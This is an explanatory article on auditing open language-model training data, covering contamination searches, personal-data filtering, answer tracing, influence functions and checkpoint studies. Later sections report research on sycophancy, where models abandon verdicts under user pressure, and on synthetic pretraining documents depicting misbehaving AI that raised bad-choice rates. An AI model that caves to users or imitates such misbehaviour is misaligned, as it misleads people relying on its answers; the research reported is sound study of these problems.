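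Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on a single machine and put a public search page online. Counting how often a short phrase appears takes less than half a second, but counting a phrase of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds. Retrieving a document of 3,000 characters can take up to 4.5 seconds. The original infini-gram retrieves documents in milliseconds and can find documents that contain two phrases at once, which their compressed index can't do efficiently. Ai2 uses the faster design for OLMoTrace, which matches a model's answers with its training text.

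With either tool, the auditor has to know what to look for. A search for a person's name finds every page that spells it the same way, but no search finds harmful content in general. People who plant documents can also choose wording that nobody would think to search for.

### Personal data and passwords

Some private information follows a recognisable pattern, so auditors can search for it without knowing the exact text. Truffle Security, which makes software that looks for leaked credentials, ran it on the December 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and reported in 2025 that it had found 11,908 working passwords and keys in 2.67 billion web pages. The software tests each candidate with the service it belongs to, so expired keys and random strings don't count. This makes false alarms rare, but the total also leaves out any kind of password the software can't test. Soldaini and colleagues ran a similar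 tool on Dolma's code and dropped every file with a match, but they describe no such step for the web pages.

Their patterns for personal data are also narrow. The team chose email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses because software can detect these with high precision. The phone pattern matches ten digits in the North American grouping, so it would miss many foreign numbers, and no pattern covers home addresses or medical details. The team judged Dolma too big to search with detectors based on trained models, such as Microsoft's Presidio.

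Ettinger and colleagues used language models to filter PDFs containing sensitive personal data out of Dolma 3. A person's name and employer are harmless on a conference paper but not on a bank statement, so the filter has to recognise the type of document. Gemma 3 12B used the first page of each PDF to classify whether it contained sensitive personal data, and the smaller Gemma 3 4B described the document from its first 5,000 characters. Rules then combined the two outputs and removed 4.9 percent of the PDFs, nearly eight million. The average PDF in the final pool is about 9,600 tokens long, so the smaller model read roughly a seventh of a typical document, and both models would probably have missed a list of patients in an appendix. An outsider can search the published pool for personal data that the models missed, but not for harmless papers removed by mistake, because those aren't in the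 pool.

Even a good model raises many false alarms at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one document in a thousand, that would be more than four million harmless documents in Dolma, and someone would have to check them or accept losing them.

Private details in images are even harder to find because they aren't in searchable text. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), by Rachel Hong and colleagues, examined about 0.1 percent of CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images, and found real people's credit cards, passports and résumés. CommonPool's makers had used software to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimated that it missed about 102 million.

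### Test questions in the training data

Contamination suits exact search well, because the auditor already has the list of things to look for. Xu and colleagues took up to 1,000 test items from each of 24 benchmarks. From each item they cut every 50-character stretch that starts at a word, and calculated

η = stretches that occur in the corpus / all stretches

An item counted as dirty if η was at least 0.8 and clean if η was below 0.2. The table shows the percentage of dirty items for some of the benchmarks in two older training corpora and two crawls from early 2025.

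| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Common Crawl, January 2025 | Common Crawl, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
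| GPQA (graduate science) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these numbers are easy to misread. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so 10 percent is three questions. The figure for SQuAD went from 2.7 to 33 percent between two crawls a few weeks apart, which suggests that a few pages can change the result a lot and that one crawl's result doesn't reliably predict the next. For SQuAD, the team searched for the passages rather than the questions. The passages come from Wikipedia, so a match may only mean that the corpus contained the article.

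A language model then sorted the dirty items by what the matching documents contained. In DCLM-baseline, 83 percent of them appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's format and 11 percent without any answer. About 1 percent were false matches, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?" in an unrelated dialogue. In the January 2025 crawl, 58 percent appeared with the correct answer in that format and 3 percent were false matches. False matches are therefore a minor problem, but missed matches may be a bigger one, because the search requires identical text, including capitalization. It counts paraphrased or translated questions as clean, and the number of such questions is unknown.

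A clean result also applies only to the corpus searched. Xu and colleagues found none of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in the Pile, DCLM-baseline or the January crawl, but Soldaini and colleagues found over 90 percent of it in Dolma. Dolma includes code from GitHub, where people store copies of whole test sets, and it also contained six other benchmarks in full. Soldaini and colleagues reported this and left the contaminated tests out of their own evaluation.

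For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed test questions from the mid-training and long-document data, because earlier research suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Their tool, decon, samples short word sequences from each document at regular intervals. When one matches a benchmark, decon checks the neighbouring text and flags the document if enough of that matches too. The first version missed SQuAD entirely because of a processing error, which is a good reason to publish such tools. Much of the contamination came from existing public datasets, some of which contained complete test sets. The team didn't focus on the pretraining mix, so test questions may well remain there, and anyone can search for them.

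The team then tested whether the contamination had affected scores by running the mid-training once with the cleaned data and once with the original. The model trained on the cleaned data scored substantially lower on SQuAD, DROP (another reading test) and a maths benchmark. Some of that drop may reflect less practice at the task rather than the loss of leaked answers, since cleaning also removed more than 60,000 of DROP's official training examples. Both models scored close to zero on a set of hard programming problems. GSM8K had leaked completely, yet the model trained without it did better on that test. Marin's developers saw the same effect and attributed it to the leaked questions being formatted differently from the test.

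Even a full copy of a test in the training data doesn't show that the model's score is inflated. To find out whether it was, Ettinger and colleagues had to train a second time on 100 billion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, a run of that length takes up to a day and a half on 512 GPUs and costs up to about $37,000 at two dollars per GPU-hour.

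## Can a model's answer be traced to the documents behind it?

The searches described so far start from something the auditor already has, such as a test question or a pattern for passwords. An auditor can also start from a model's answer and look for training text that resembles it, or estimate which training text caused it. A program can find similar text among trillions of tokens within seconds. Finding the cause is much harder, but it is usually what an auditor wants. If a model recommends a dangerous drug dose, the developer needs to know which documents to remove so that the next model doesn't do the same.

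A document that matches a model's answer may not have caused it. The model may have learned the same fact from hundreds of pages that word it differently, in which case deleting the matching page from the training data would not change the answer. A model can also learn from a page that shares no phrases with its answer.

### Matching an answer with OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace looks for resemblance. It is part of Ai2's public chat site, where it highlights phrases in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data and lists the documents that contain them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a version for OLMo 2 32B that covers pretraining, mid-training and post-training data, 3.2 billion documents in all. It works in five steps:

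1. Find every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer such stretch. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, and it can't begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. Keep the least probable stretches, one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten passages that contain each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
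4. Merge stretches that overlap, and merge passages that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. The program compares each document with the user's prompt and the answer together.

The first step takes the most computing. An answer of 458 tokens contains about 105,000 stretches, and checking them one by one would be slow. Liu and colleagues find the longest match from each starting position with a single lookup. They search infini-gram's suffix array, the alphabetical list explained in the previous section, for the whole rest of the answer from that position. The training data will hardly ever contain all of it, but the search still ends where it would belong in the list. Texts that begin alike are next to each other, so the entry just before or just after that place must begin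 with the longest match.

Suppose the training data is "to be or not to be", as in the earlier table, and the answer is "to be happy". The answer belongs between row 5 ("to be") and row 6 ("to be or not to be"). Both rows share the answer's first two words, so the longest match starting at the first word is "to be". Starting at the second word, "be happy" belongs between rows 1 and 2 and matches only "be". The program drops this match because "to be" already contains it. The third word, "happy", matches nothing. The lookups don't depend on one another, so the program can run them in parallel.

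For the 458-token answer, 5 percent is 22.9, which the program rounds up to 23 stretches. To choose them, it multiplies the frequencies f of the tokens in each stretch:

P = f(x₁) · f(x₂) · … · f(xₙ)

Multiplying the token frequencies gives 10⁻¹² for a phrase of six common tokens that each make up 1 percent of the corpus, and 10⁻²⁰ for a phrase of four rare tokens that each appear once in 100,000 tokens. The program selects the phrase with the lower product, which here is the shorter one. The team also tried keeping the longest phrases, but the documents found that way were less relevant.

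Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps on 98 conversations, with answers that averaged 458 tokens. The steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on a machine with 40 terabytes of fast storage and no GPU. A human expert then graded the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. GPT-4o's grades were slightly lower, at 1.73 and 1.28, but mostly agreed with the expert's. The team used GPT-4o's grades to adjust the settings, after which those grades rose to 1.82 and 1.50. Because GPT-4o also guided the tuning, its final grades may slightly overstate the documents' relevance.

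In one of the team's examples, OLMo solved a problem from the 2024 AIME competition. OLMoTrace found one step of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the post-training data. The model may have learned the step from that document, but the same calculation appears in many textbooks, and the match doesn't show whether the model would have failed without the document. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matched documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it.

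Exact matching can also miss a real source. A model that writes code may keep the structure of a training example but rename the variables to suit the user. Each new name breaks the match, so an exact search finds only the fragments in between. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, therefore consider exact matching inadequate for generated code. To imitate renaming, they replaced some of the frequent words in each snippet with random characters, and they built a search that tolerates such changes. A small neural network picks the 100 most similar files, and a plagiarism detector then compares short fingerprints of the code. For snippets of 60 tokens or more, this ranked the true source up to 5.4 percent better than fingerprints alone.

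The search covered only 100,000 files, while real training sets contain billions. The team also left out code that a model has changed more heavily, because such code may draw on many files rather than one. The same is probably true of most of what a language model writes.

### How influence functions estimate cause

Influence functions are the main method for estimating how training documents causally affect a model's answers. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. They estimate how much worse a model would do on a question q if document z had been missing from the training data. Measuring this directly requires retraining the model without z and comparing the results. Doing so for every document would take billions of training runs, so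 influence functions estimate the result from the finished model.

Suppose training on n documents has reached the weights θ* that minimize the average loss. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that give how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. At θ*, the gradient of the average loss is zero. The derivation from here has three steps.

1. Taking z out of the average removes its share of the gradient, ∇L(z)/n. What remains is no longer zero, so the weights would move if training continued.
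2. How far they would move depends on how curved the loss is. In a steep valley they soon reach the new lowest point, and in a flat one they travel further. The Hessian H, a table with a row and a column for every weight, describes this curvature. The weights settle where the gradient is zero again, so H·Δ − ∇L(z)/n = 0, and the shift is Δ = H⁻¹∇L(z)/n.
3. The gradient of the loss on the question, ∇L(q), converts the shift into a change in that loss.

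Together these give the influence of z on q:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Removing z changes the loss on the question by about I(z, q)/n. If the number is positive, the document was helping.

We can try this on a model with a single weight. Suppose the model always guesses the same number θ, the training data is 100 numbers with an average of 3, and the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². Training gives θ* = 3, and H is 1. If we remove a training number of 13, whose gradient is 3 − 13 = −10, the weight should shift by −10/100 = −0.1. On a test number of 5, the gradient is 3 − 5 = −2, so the loss should rise by (−2) · (−0.1) = 0.2. When we retrain on the other 99 numbers, θ becomes 2.899 and the loss rises by 0.207.

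For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have 49 billion billion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Researchers therefore approximate it. The crudest method leaves the Hessian out and measures how similar the two gradients are. TrackStar compresses the gradients and estimates the Hessian from how the compressed values vary together. K-FAC handles each layer separately and approximates its part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables. All three methods still need a gradient for every document they score.

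The theory also makes assumptions that rarely hold for language models. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that developers seldom train a model to the lowest point of its loss, and that the loss around the final weights often isn't shaped like a valley. The usual mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates. Even a perfect estimate for one document could mislead an auditor. If fifty pages state the same falsehood, removing any one may make no difference, so each would seem harmless.

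### How accurate the estimates are

In an early test on several tasks, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings (*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*). They blamed the approximations, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged and, more basically, the fact that a model's weights can change without a matching change in its behaviour.

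The most convincing way to check influence scores is to train many models on random halves of the data, use the scores to predict how well each model will do on a given text, and compare the predicted ranking with the real one. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) does this with GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 100 random halves of a small text collection. At Olmo 3's training cost, 100 half-length runs would cost well over $100 million, so most of the evidence comes from small models or from fine-tuning.

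Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to test methods that rank training sentences by their influence on a model's answer. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without any sentences that had a certain grammatical feature, then kept the test cases that only the first model got right. The removed sentences had presumably made the difference, so a good method should rank them highest. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the feature. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the share was at most 30 percent, while BM25, which only compares words, reached 100 percent.

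The team ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version of a test sentence than an incorrect one. For reflexive pronouns, the ranking didn't work well without such a pair, and an auditor usually has only the model's answer.

Facts were harder to trace than most of the grammar. For facts such as the capital of Poland, at most 35 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both the country and the city. Many of the others mentioned only one. With Wikipedia as training data, fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked high, because the scoring method gives a single name more weight in a very short text. But some of these sentences may have mattered. The full Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the tested facts, and a model trained without the sentences that linked the two names still got about 60 percent of those right. Some of those correct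 answers may have been lucky guesses, and the filter may have missed some sentences. Still, many facts seem to have no small set of source documents that an auditor could point to.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value, so that only those documents could have taught the model the answer. With one document per function, an influence method called TRAK found the right document about 90 percent of the time. With fifty documents per function, it found less than 10 percent of them, and a method related to K-FAC fell from 70 to 45 percent. When the team added irrelevant documents phrased like the test question, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. BM25 performed well throughout because the invented names were easy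 to search for.

Much of the trouble came from the loss. If a model gives the correct token a probability p, the usual loss is −log p. The team replaced it with −log(p/(1 − p)), and the two gradients are related by

∇(usual loss) = (1 − p) · ∇(new loss)

When the model is 99 percent sure of a token, the usual loss gives a gradient a hundred times smaller than the new loss does. The tokens that state a fact are often ones the model is this sure of, because it has learned the fact well. The usual method then averages over the whole document, which weakens the signal further. When Yu and colleagues used the new loss and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

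The new loss also did better on an existing benchmark of real facts, in a test where the top-ranked documents were removed and the model was retrained. Accuracy on the facts dropped by 8 percent with TRAK's original scores and by 40 percent with the new loss. However, both this test and the earlier one used fine-tuning data, which is tiny next to a pretraining corpus. Web corpora are also full of repeated facts and similar pages, the two conditions that hurt the standard methods most.

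Safety auditors often want to trace something vaguer than a fact, such as malicious behaviour. In *Concept Influence*, a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers fine-tuned a model on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples meant to make it malicious. Standard influence functions picked up the subjects mentioned in the question put to the model, such as tax relief or food, but missed the malice.

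### Tracing social reasoning in Olmo 3

Even if scores for single documents are this noisy, averages over many documents may still be useful. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty of Georgia Tech and their colleagues (2026) tried this on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They wanted to know which parts of the training data support social reasoning, the ability to work out what people feel, want or intend. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, they could answer this only with a fully open model, because they had to be sure that the model had trained on the documents they examined.

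Dolma 3 has about 1.26 billion different documents. The team sorted most of them by topic and format, with 24 of each, giving 576 categories such as "literature, customer support" or "politics, documentation". It then drew up to 10,000 documents from each category, about 5.68 million in total, and used TrackStar to estimate how much each one influenced the model's answers on four benchmarks. SocialIQA asks about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning. The other two are parts of MMLU that test knowledge, one of social science and one of science and technology.

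Matlin and colleagues averaged the scores within each category and compared the results across four benchmarks. Three had similar profiles, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.86, but SocialIQA's correlation with them was at most 0.22. Customer support about literature helped SocialIQA most, scoring 16 standard deviations above the average category, but it scored below average for the other three benchmarks. Manuals and other documentation helped those three most.

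These are averages per document, and the largest category is more than 100,000 times as big as the smallest, according to Matlin and colleagues' project page. A rare kind of text can therefore top the list without having contributed much to the model overall. The team also took the gradients for the questions from the Instruct model and those for the documents from the base model, which adds another approximation.

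The team used unlearning to test whether the influential documents mattered. It adjusted the base model's weights to make 200 chosen documents less probable while preserving the model's performance on documents from other topics. It stopped once the chosen documents were as improbable under the model as scrambled versions of them. For each of the 24 topics, the team did this with the documents that had the highest influence on a benchmark and again with random documents from the same topic. It did each run three times, giving 72 comparisons per benchmark. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost, at the median, after unlearning the influential documents than after unlearning the random ones.

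| Benchmark | Accuracy before unlearning (%) | Extra loss (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3 | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 59.7 | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 75.2 | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4 | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The result for SocialIQA is clear, although 1.6 points is a small effect. The difference could be zero for the two MMLU sets, and the random documents did slightly more damage than the influential ones for ARC-Challenge. The paper describes the random and influential sets as equal in size, but the team's data page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), lists 1,000 random documents and 200 influential ones. If the data page is right, the SocialIQA result is stronger, because a fifth as many documents did more harm.

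So influence scores can find documents that matter more for this model's social reasoning than others on the same topic. But the test didn't check the map's most striking finding, the importance of customer support text about literature, because the team unlearned documents by topic without separating the formats. They left that finer test for future work. The test also can't show which individual documents helped or how.

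Unlearning a document can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the document's text, so the result isn't equivalent to a model that never read it. In related runs with 2,000 documents each, Matlin and colleagues found that unlearning random documents from the whole corpus usually did about as much harm as unlearning a single topic. In one comparison, unlearning documents chosen for the MMLU social science questions hurt performance far more on the other three benchmarks.

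The project took about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000 at $2 an hour. A well-funded university group could afford that, but an individual volunteer could not. The paper's August revision reports the same work on two other models with open training data. The unlearning effect appeared there too, but the map of helpful categories was different for each corpus, so an auditor can't assume that the map for Olmo 3 applies to a closed model.

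### Where stated confidence comes from

Chatbots often state how confident they are in an answer, and the stated confidence is often too high. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, searched the open training data of several OLMo models for the source of these statements. They had a model answer a question and then give the probability that its answer was right. For each case, they used BM25 to fetch ten training documents similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for a probability. They then compared gradients to estimate which documents had more influence on the stated probability.

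In OLMo 2 7B, the documents about the subject won about 59 percent of the comparisons with documents that merely talked about confidence. In the larger OLMo 2 13B, they won only about 44 percent. Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The team compared gradients without correcting for curvature, and a similar shortcut was the weakest method in tests by Sindlinger and colleagues. The team used BM25 to choose all the candidates, so they could not include a document that shaped the model's confidence but shared no words with the question or the request. The team acknowledges that single scores are noisy and relies on totals. It didn't remove any documents and retrain, so it can't tell whether the 13B model would state different probabilities without the documents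 about confidence.

*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler test that doesn't need influence scores. OLMo 2 answered questions about facts from its training corpus and about events after its release, then judged whether each answer was right. The 32-billion-parameter model correctly judged 80 to 84 percent of its answers about facts it had seen, but only 53 to 55 percent of those about later events. Nobody could have reliably sorted the questions into these two groups without the corpus.

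Even so, the study doesn't settle whether the model can judge if its own answers are correct. The 32B model got 80 to 83 percent of the familiar questions right, so it would have scored about the same on judging its answers by calling them all correct. The 7B model showed the opposite pattern. It judged its answers more accurately on later events (61 to 66 percent) than on familiar facts (28 to 34 percent), as one would expect from a model that marks nearly all its answers wrong. Ye and colleagues had also dropped every question about later events that any of the three model sizes answered correctly even once in a preliminary test. They point out that the remaining questions are unusually hard, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of missing training data from that of difficulty.

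## What do checkpoints show about when a behaviour arose?

Influence functions and unlearning both start from a finished model, but an auditor with the checkpoints can run the same test on copies saved throughout training and see when the answers changed. If the developer also published the order of the training data, the auditor can look up the data the model was trained on just before the change.

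### Models that read the same text in the same order

The research group EleutherAI built its Pythia models for this kind of study. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Within each set of eight, every model trained on the same text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps. The team saved each model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every 1,000th step, for a total of 154 checkpoints per model.

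When the order of the training data is known, an auditor can tell what a model had and hadn't been trained on at each step. For example, a document in the batch for step 40,250 can't have affected the checkpoint from step 40,000. If that checkpoint already recites the document, the model must have learned the text from another copy. The team published a program that lists the contents of every batch. Searching the Pile isn't enough, because the models trained on it stopped after 300 billion of its 334 billion tokens. Because the models share the same order, different data can't explain why a large model behaves differently from a small one at the same step.

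Biderman and colleagues used the order to test a common assumption about memorisation. They expected the models to memorise late text more, because there was less time to blend it with everything else. They gave the 12-billion-parameter model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 32. If the position in the order made no difference, the number k of memorised sequences in a batch should follow a Poisson distribution,

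P(k) = λᵏ · e^(−λ) / k!

with the same average λ from the beginning of training to the end. The counts fitted this very well. A developer therefore can't protect private text by moving it to a better place in the order. The team suggests putting such text early anyway, so that someone can notice the memorisation before the run is over.

The Olmo 3 team assumed the opposite when it focused on removing test questions from the later stages. Both could be right, because Pythia was trained in one long stage without separate mid-training, so its result may not apply to the small, selective datasets used last in training Olmo 3.

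Earlier research had found that models answer better when the numbers or names in a question are common in the training data. In another case study, Biderman and colleagues examined when this link arises. They counted how often each term had occurred in the training data up to each checkpoint and compared the counts with accuracy on arithmetic and trivia questions. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, the link appeared after step 65,000, 45 percent of the way through training. It was largely absent in smaller models, which rarely answered correctly.

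### How much depends on chance

Each original Pythia model comes from a single run, and another run might have gone differently. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 models, giving ten runs for each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs differ only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the documents.

Average scores were similar from seed to seed, but individual answers were not. The team measured agreement between runs on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa:

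κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa between runs settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions where two runs would agree a quarter of the time by chance, this means they give the same answer about 62 percent of the time. So two models with the same size, data and recipe can disagree on more than a third of the questions. These models are very small, and larger ones may guess less and agree more. Still, an auditor who finds that one model fails a question and another passes it shouldn't attribute the difference to the data without checking a second seed.

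The timing of learning was steadier, with most of the improvement coming between steps 1,000 and 100,000 in nearly all runs. The exceptions were two of the ten 410-million-parameter runs, in which the loss suddenly jumped and accuracy ended up lower. Statistics of the weights in these two runs had begun to look unusual long before the test scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably, which is too late to save much computing.

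### When Olmo 3 began to give in to users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to change its answer to suit a user who has offered no new evidence. Researchers usually attribute it to post-training, which can reward agreement. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied when it arises, using 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints come from 30 lineages, which are paths from early training to a released model.

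Checkpoints are hard to compare on this, because each might give a different first answer and so have a different answer to defend. Huang and Cai therefore wrote the first answer themselves. Each trial goes like this:

1. The user presents a short first-person story and asks whether the action was morally wrong or acceptable. In one of the 240 stories, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy.
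2. The researchers insert a verdict as if the model had given it. They run every story with both verdicts.
3. The user states the opposite opinion, or merely asks something like "Are you sure?", or makes a neutral remark.
4. The user asks for a final verdict, and the researchers read off the probability of each of the two words.

The main measure, capitulation, is

S = P(verdict changes after the opposite opinion) − P(verdict changes after the neutral remark)

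At the end of its first pretraining stage, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 dropped the inserted verdict 46 percent of the time after a neutral remark. Without this control rate to subtract, much of the model's tendency to drop verdicts would have looked like sycophancy.

Capitulation was 0.24 at that point and rose to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of mid-training, or about 4 billion tokens. Huang and Cai link the rise to the instruction data that enters the mix at this stage. According to their published rates, the opposite opinion changed about 70 percent of verdicts before these steps and 91 percent after, while the neutral remark changed 46 percent before and about 32 percent after. So roughly two fifths of the rise came from the model sticking to its verdict more often when nobody objected. The model was about as likely as before to follow an opinion given in a single message, with no earlier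 verdict to defend. Some of the change may simply be the result of the model learning how a conversation works.

Among the other lineages, K2-Horizon 3.7B gave in to users from its first public checkpoint onwards. Apertus 8B had low capitulation until SFT, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27, even though its pretraining data included instruction-style text. In most lineages the behaviour was present before post-training, which then moved it up or down by a median of 0.11. This is fairly strong evidence that preference training isn't the only origin of sycophancy.

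Checkpoints are much weaker evidence of what caused a behaviour than of when it arose. Olmo 3's mid-training added instruction data, but also far more maths, code and worked reasoning, any of which could have contributed. Huang and Cai write that they "localize changes without isolating a causal ingredient". Even the 4 billion tokens in those 2,000 steps are far too many for anyone to read in search of an explanation.

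*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) examined both when a behaviour arose and what causes it inside the model. The researchers gave models stories in which someone moves an object while its owner is either away or watching, then asked where the owner will look for it. When the question contained the word "thinks", models did better if the owner's belief was false and worse if it was true. OLMo 2's checkpoints show that this pattern arose during pretraining. The researchers then altered the model's internal values along a direction associated with "think" and concluded that this direction drives the pattern. An experiment like this can identify a cause inside the model, but not the training text that produced it.

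Checkpoints can also be too far apart to show when a behaviour arose. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured when models begin to prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book". In Pythia this began within about 100 million tokens, or the first 50 steps, which is visible only because Pythia has extra checkpoints from its first 512 steps. Ai2 published no Olmo 3 checkpoints from that early, so nobody outside Ai2 can see when it began in Olmo 3.

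### Models from the same base give in on different questions

Developers often build several assistants from one base model, and an auditor without access to one of them might study another instead. Huang and Cai's results suggest that this works poorly for sycophancy. Two companies post-trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, producing Hermes 3 and Meta's Instruct model. On the peanut story, the opposite opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12 to 94 percent in Hermes 3, but only from 49 to 60 percent in Instruct.

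To see whether this holds more widely, they tried to predict on which questions each released model gives in most. They began with a prediction from the other model's answers without any pressure, and then measured how much its answers under pressure improved on it:

I = 1 − (error with the answers under pressure) / (error without them)

For Tülu 3 8B, which Ai2 made from the same Llama base, the model's own post-DPO checkpoint removed 85 percent of the remaining error, while a sibling removed 19 percent. Base models removed very little, with a median of 3 percent across 29 lineages. The exceptions were Olmo 3's RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO. For these models, the base model removed between 33 and 94 percent.

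The study also simulates an audit, in which the aim is to find the 48 questions, a fifth of the total, where pressure changes Tülu 3 70B's verdict most. A list based on the model's DPO checkpoint includes 90 percent of them, compared with about 50 percent for a list based on a sibling model and 20 percent for a random list. The DPO result is less useful than it sounds, since anyone with the released weights can test the final model directly, and reinforcement learning after DPO usually changed the pattern very little. The sibling result matters more, because an auditor who studies an open relative of a closed model would get a list that is better than chance but still misses about half of the worst cases.

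Huang and Cai didn't repeat any training with other seeds, so they can't tell how much of the difference between siblings comes from the recipes. Some of it may come from the kind of randomness that van der Wal and colleagues found, but an auditor has the same problem whatever the cause.

### Changing the data and training again

Outsiders who have the data and code can change the data, train again and compare the two models, which is a stronger test than finding when a behaviour arose. Biderman and colleagues reduced the computation needed by repeating only the end of training. They went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and continued from there. Nothing else about the data or its order changed, so a clear difference from the original model must come from the pronouns. Models of all four sizes tested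 relied less on gender stereotypes when working out which worker a pronoun referred to. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. General language ability suffered only slightly.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained some on ordinary web text and others on the same text with documents related to a hazardous area of biology filtered out and replaced, so that the total amount stayed the same. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on questions about that subject and about as well on everything else. Their knowledge of the subject stayed low even after a good deal of further training meant to restore it, although they could still use information given in the prompt.

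The filtering experiment measures a causal effect that influence scores only estimate, but it measures the combined effect of a large group of documents. The stricter filter removed more than 8 percent of the corpus, and the experiment can't show which of those documents mattered.

The method may also work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, which had been trained on text without toxic content, and found that they weren't consistently harder to make toxic. The researchers suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small part of the data, while a general tendency doesn't depend on any particular documents. A model may even need examples of bad behaviour in its training data to learn to avoid it.

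Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used the method to test whether the many stories and articles about dangerous AI teach models to misbehave. They took the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as a baseline and trained three others. For one, they filtered out most text about AI. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the tokens, that showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Each test question describes a situation and offers a good and a bad course of action. The table shows how often each model chose the bad one, as a percentage, before post-training.

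| Training data | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Good examples clearly helped, including on questions that no document had covered. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that guessed would make the bad choice half the time, so 45 and 51 percent are both close to chance, and on the other questions the added documents made no difference. Filtering helped, but it removed about 9 percent of the text, including neutral discussion of AI, so the improvement may not come from removing the negative stories.

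Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, using Olmo 3's public SFT data and a similar DPO recipe. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the baseline still made the bad choice 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on good examples. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI now did better than the baseline. The team suggests that bad examples make the behaviour easier to correct in post-training, but with only one run per model, the result could also be due to chance.

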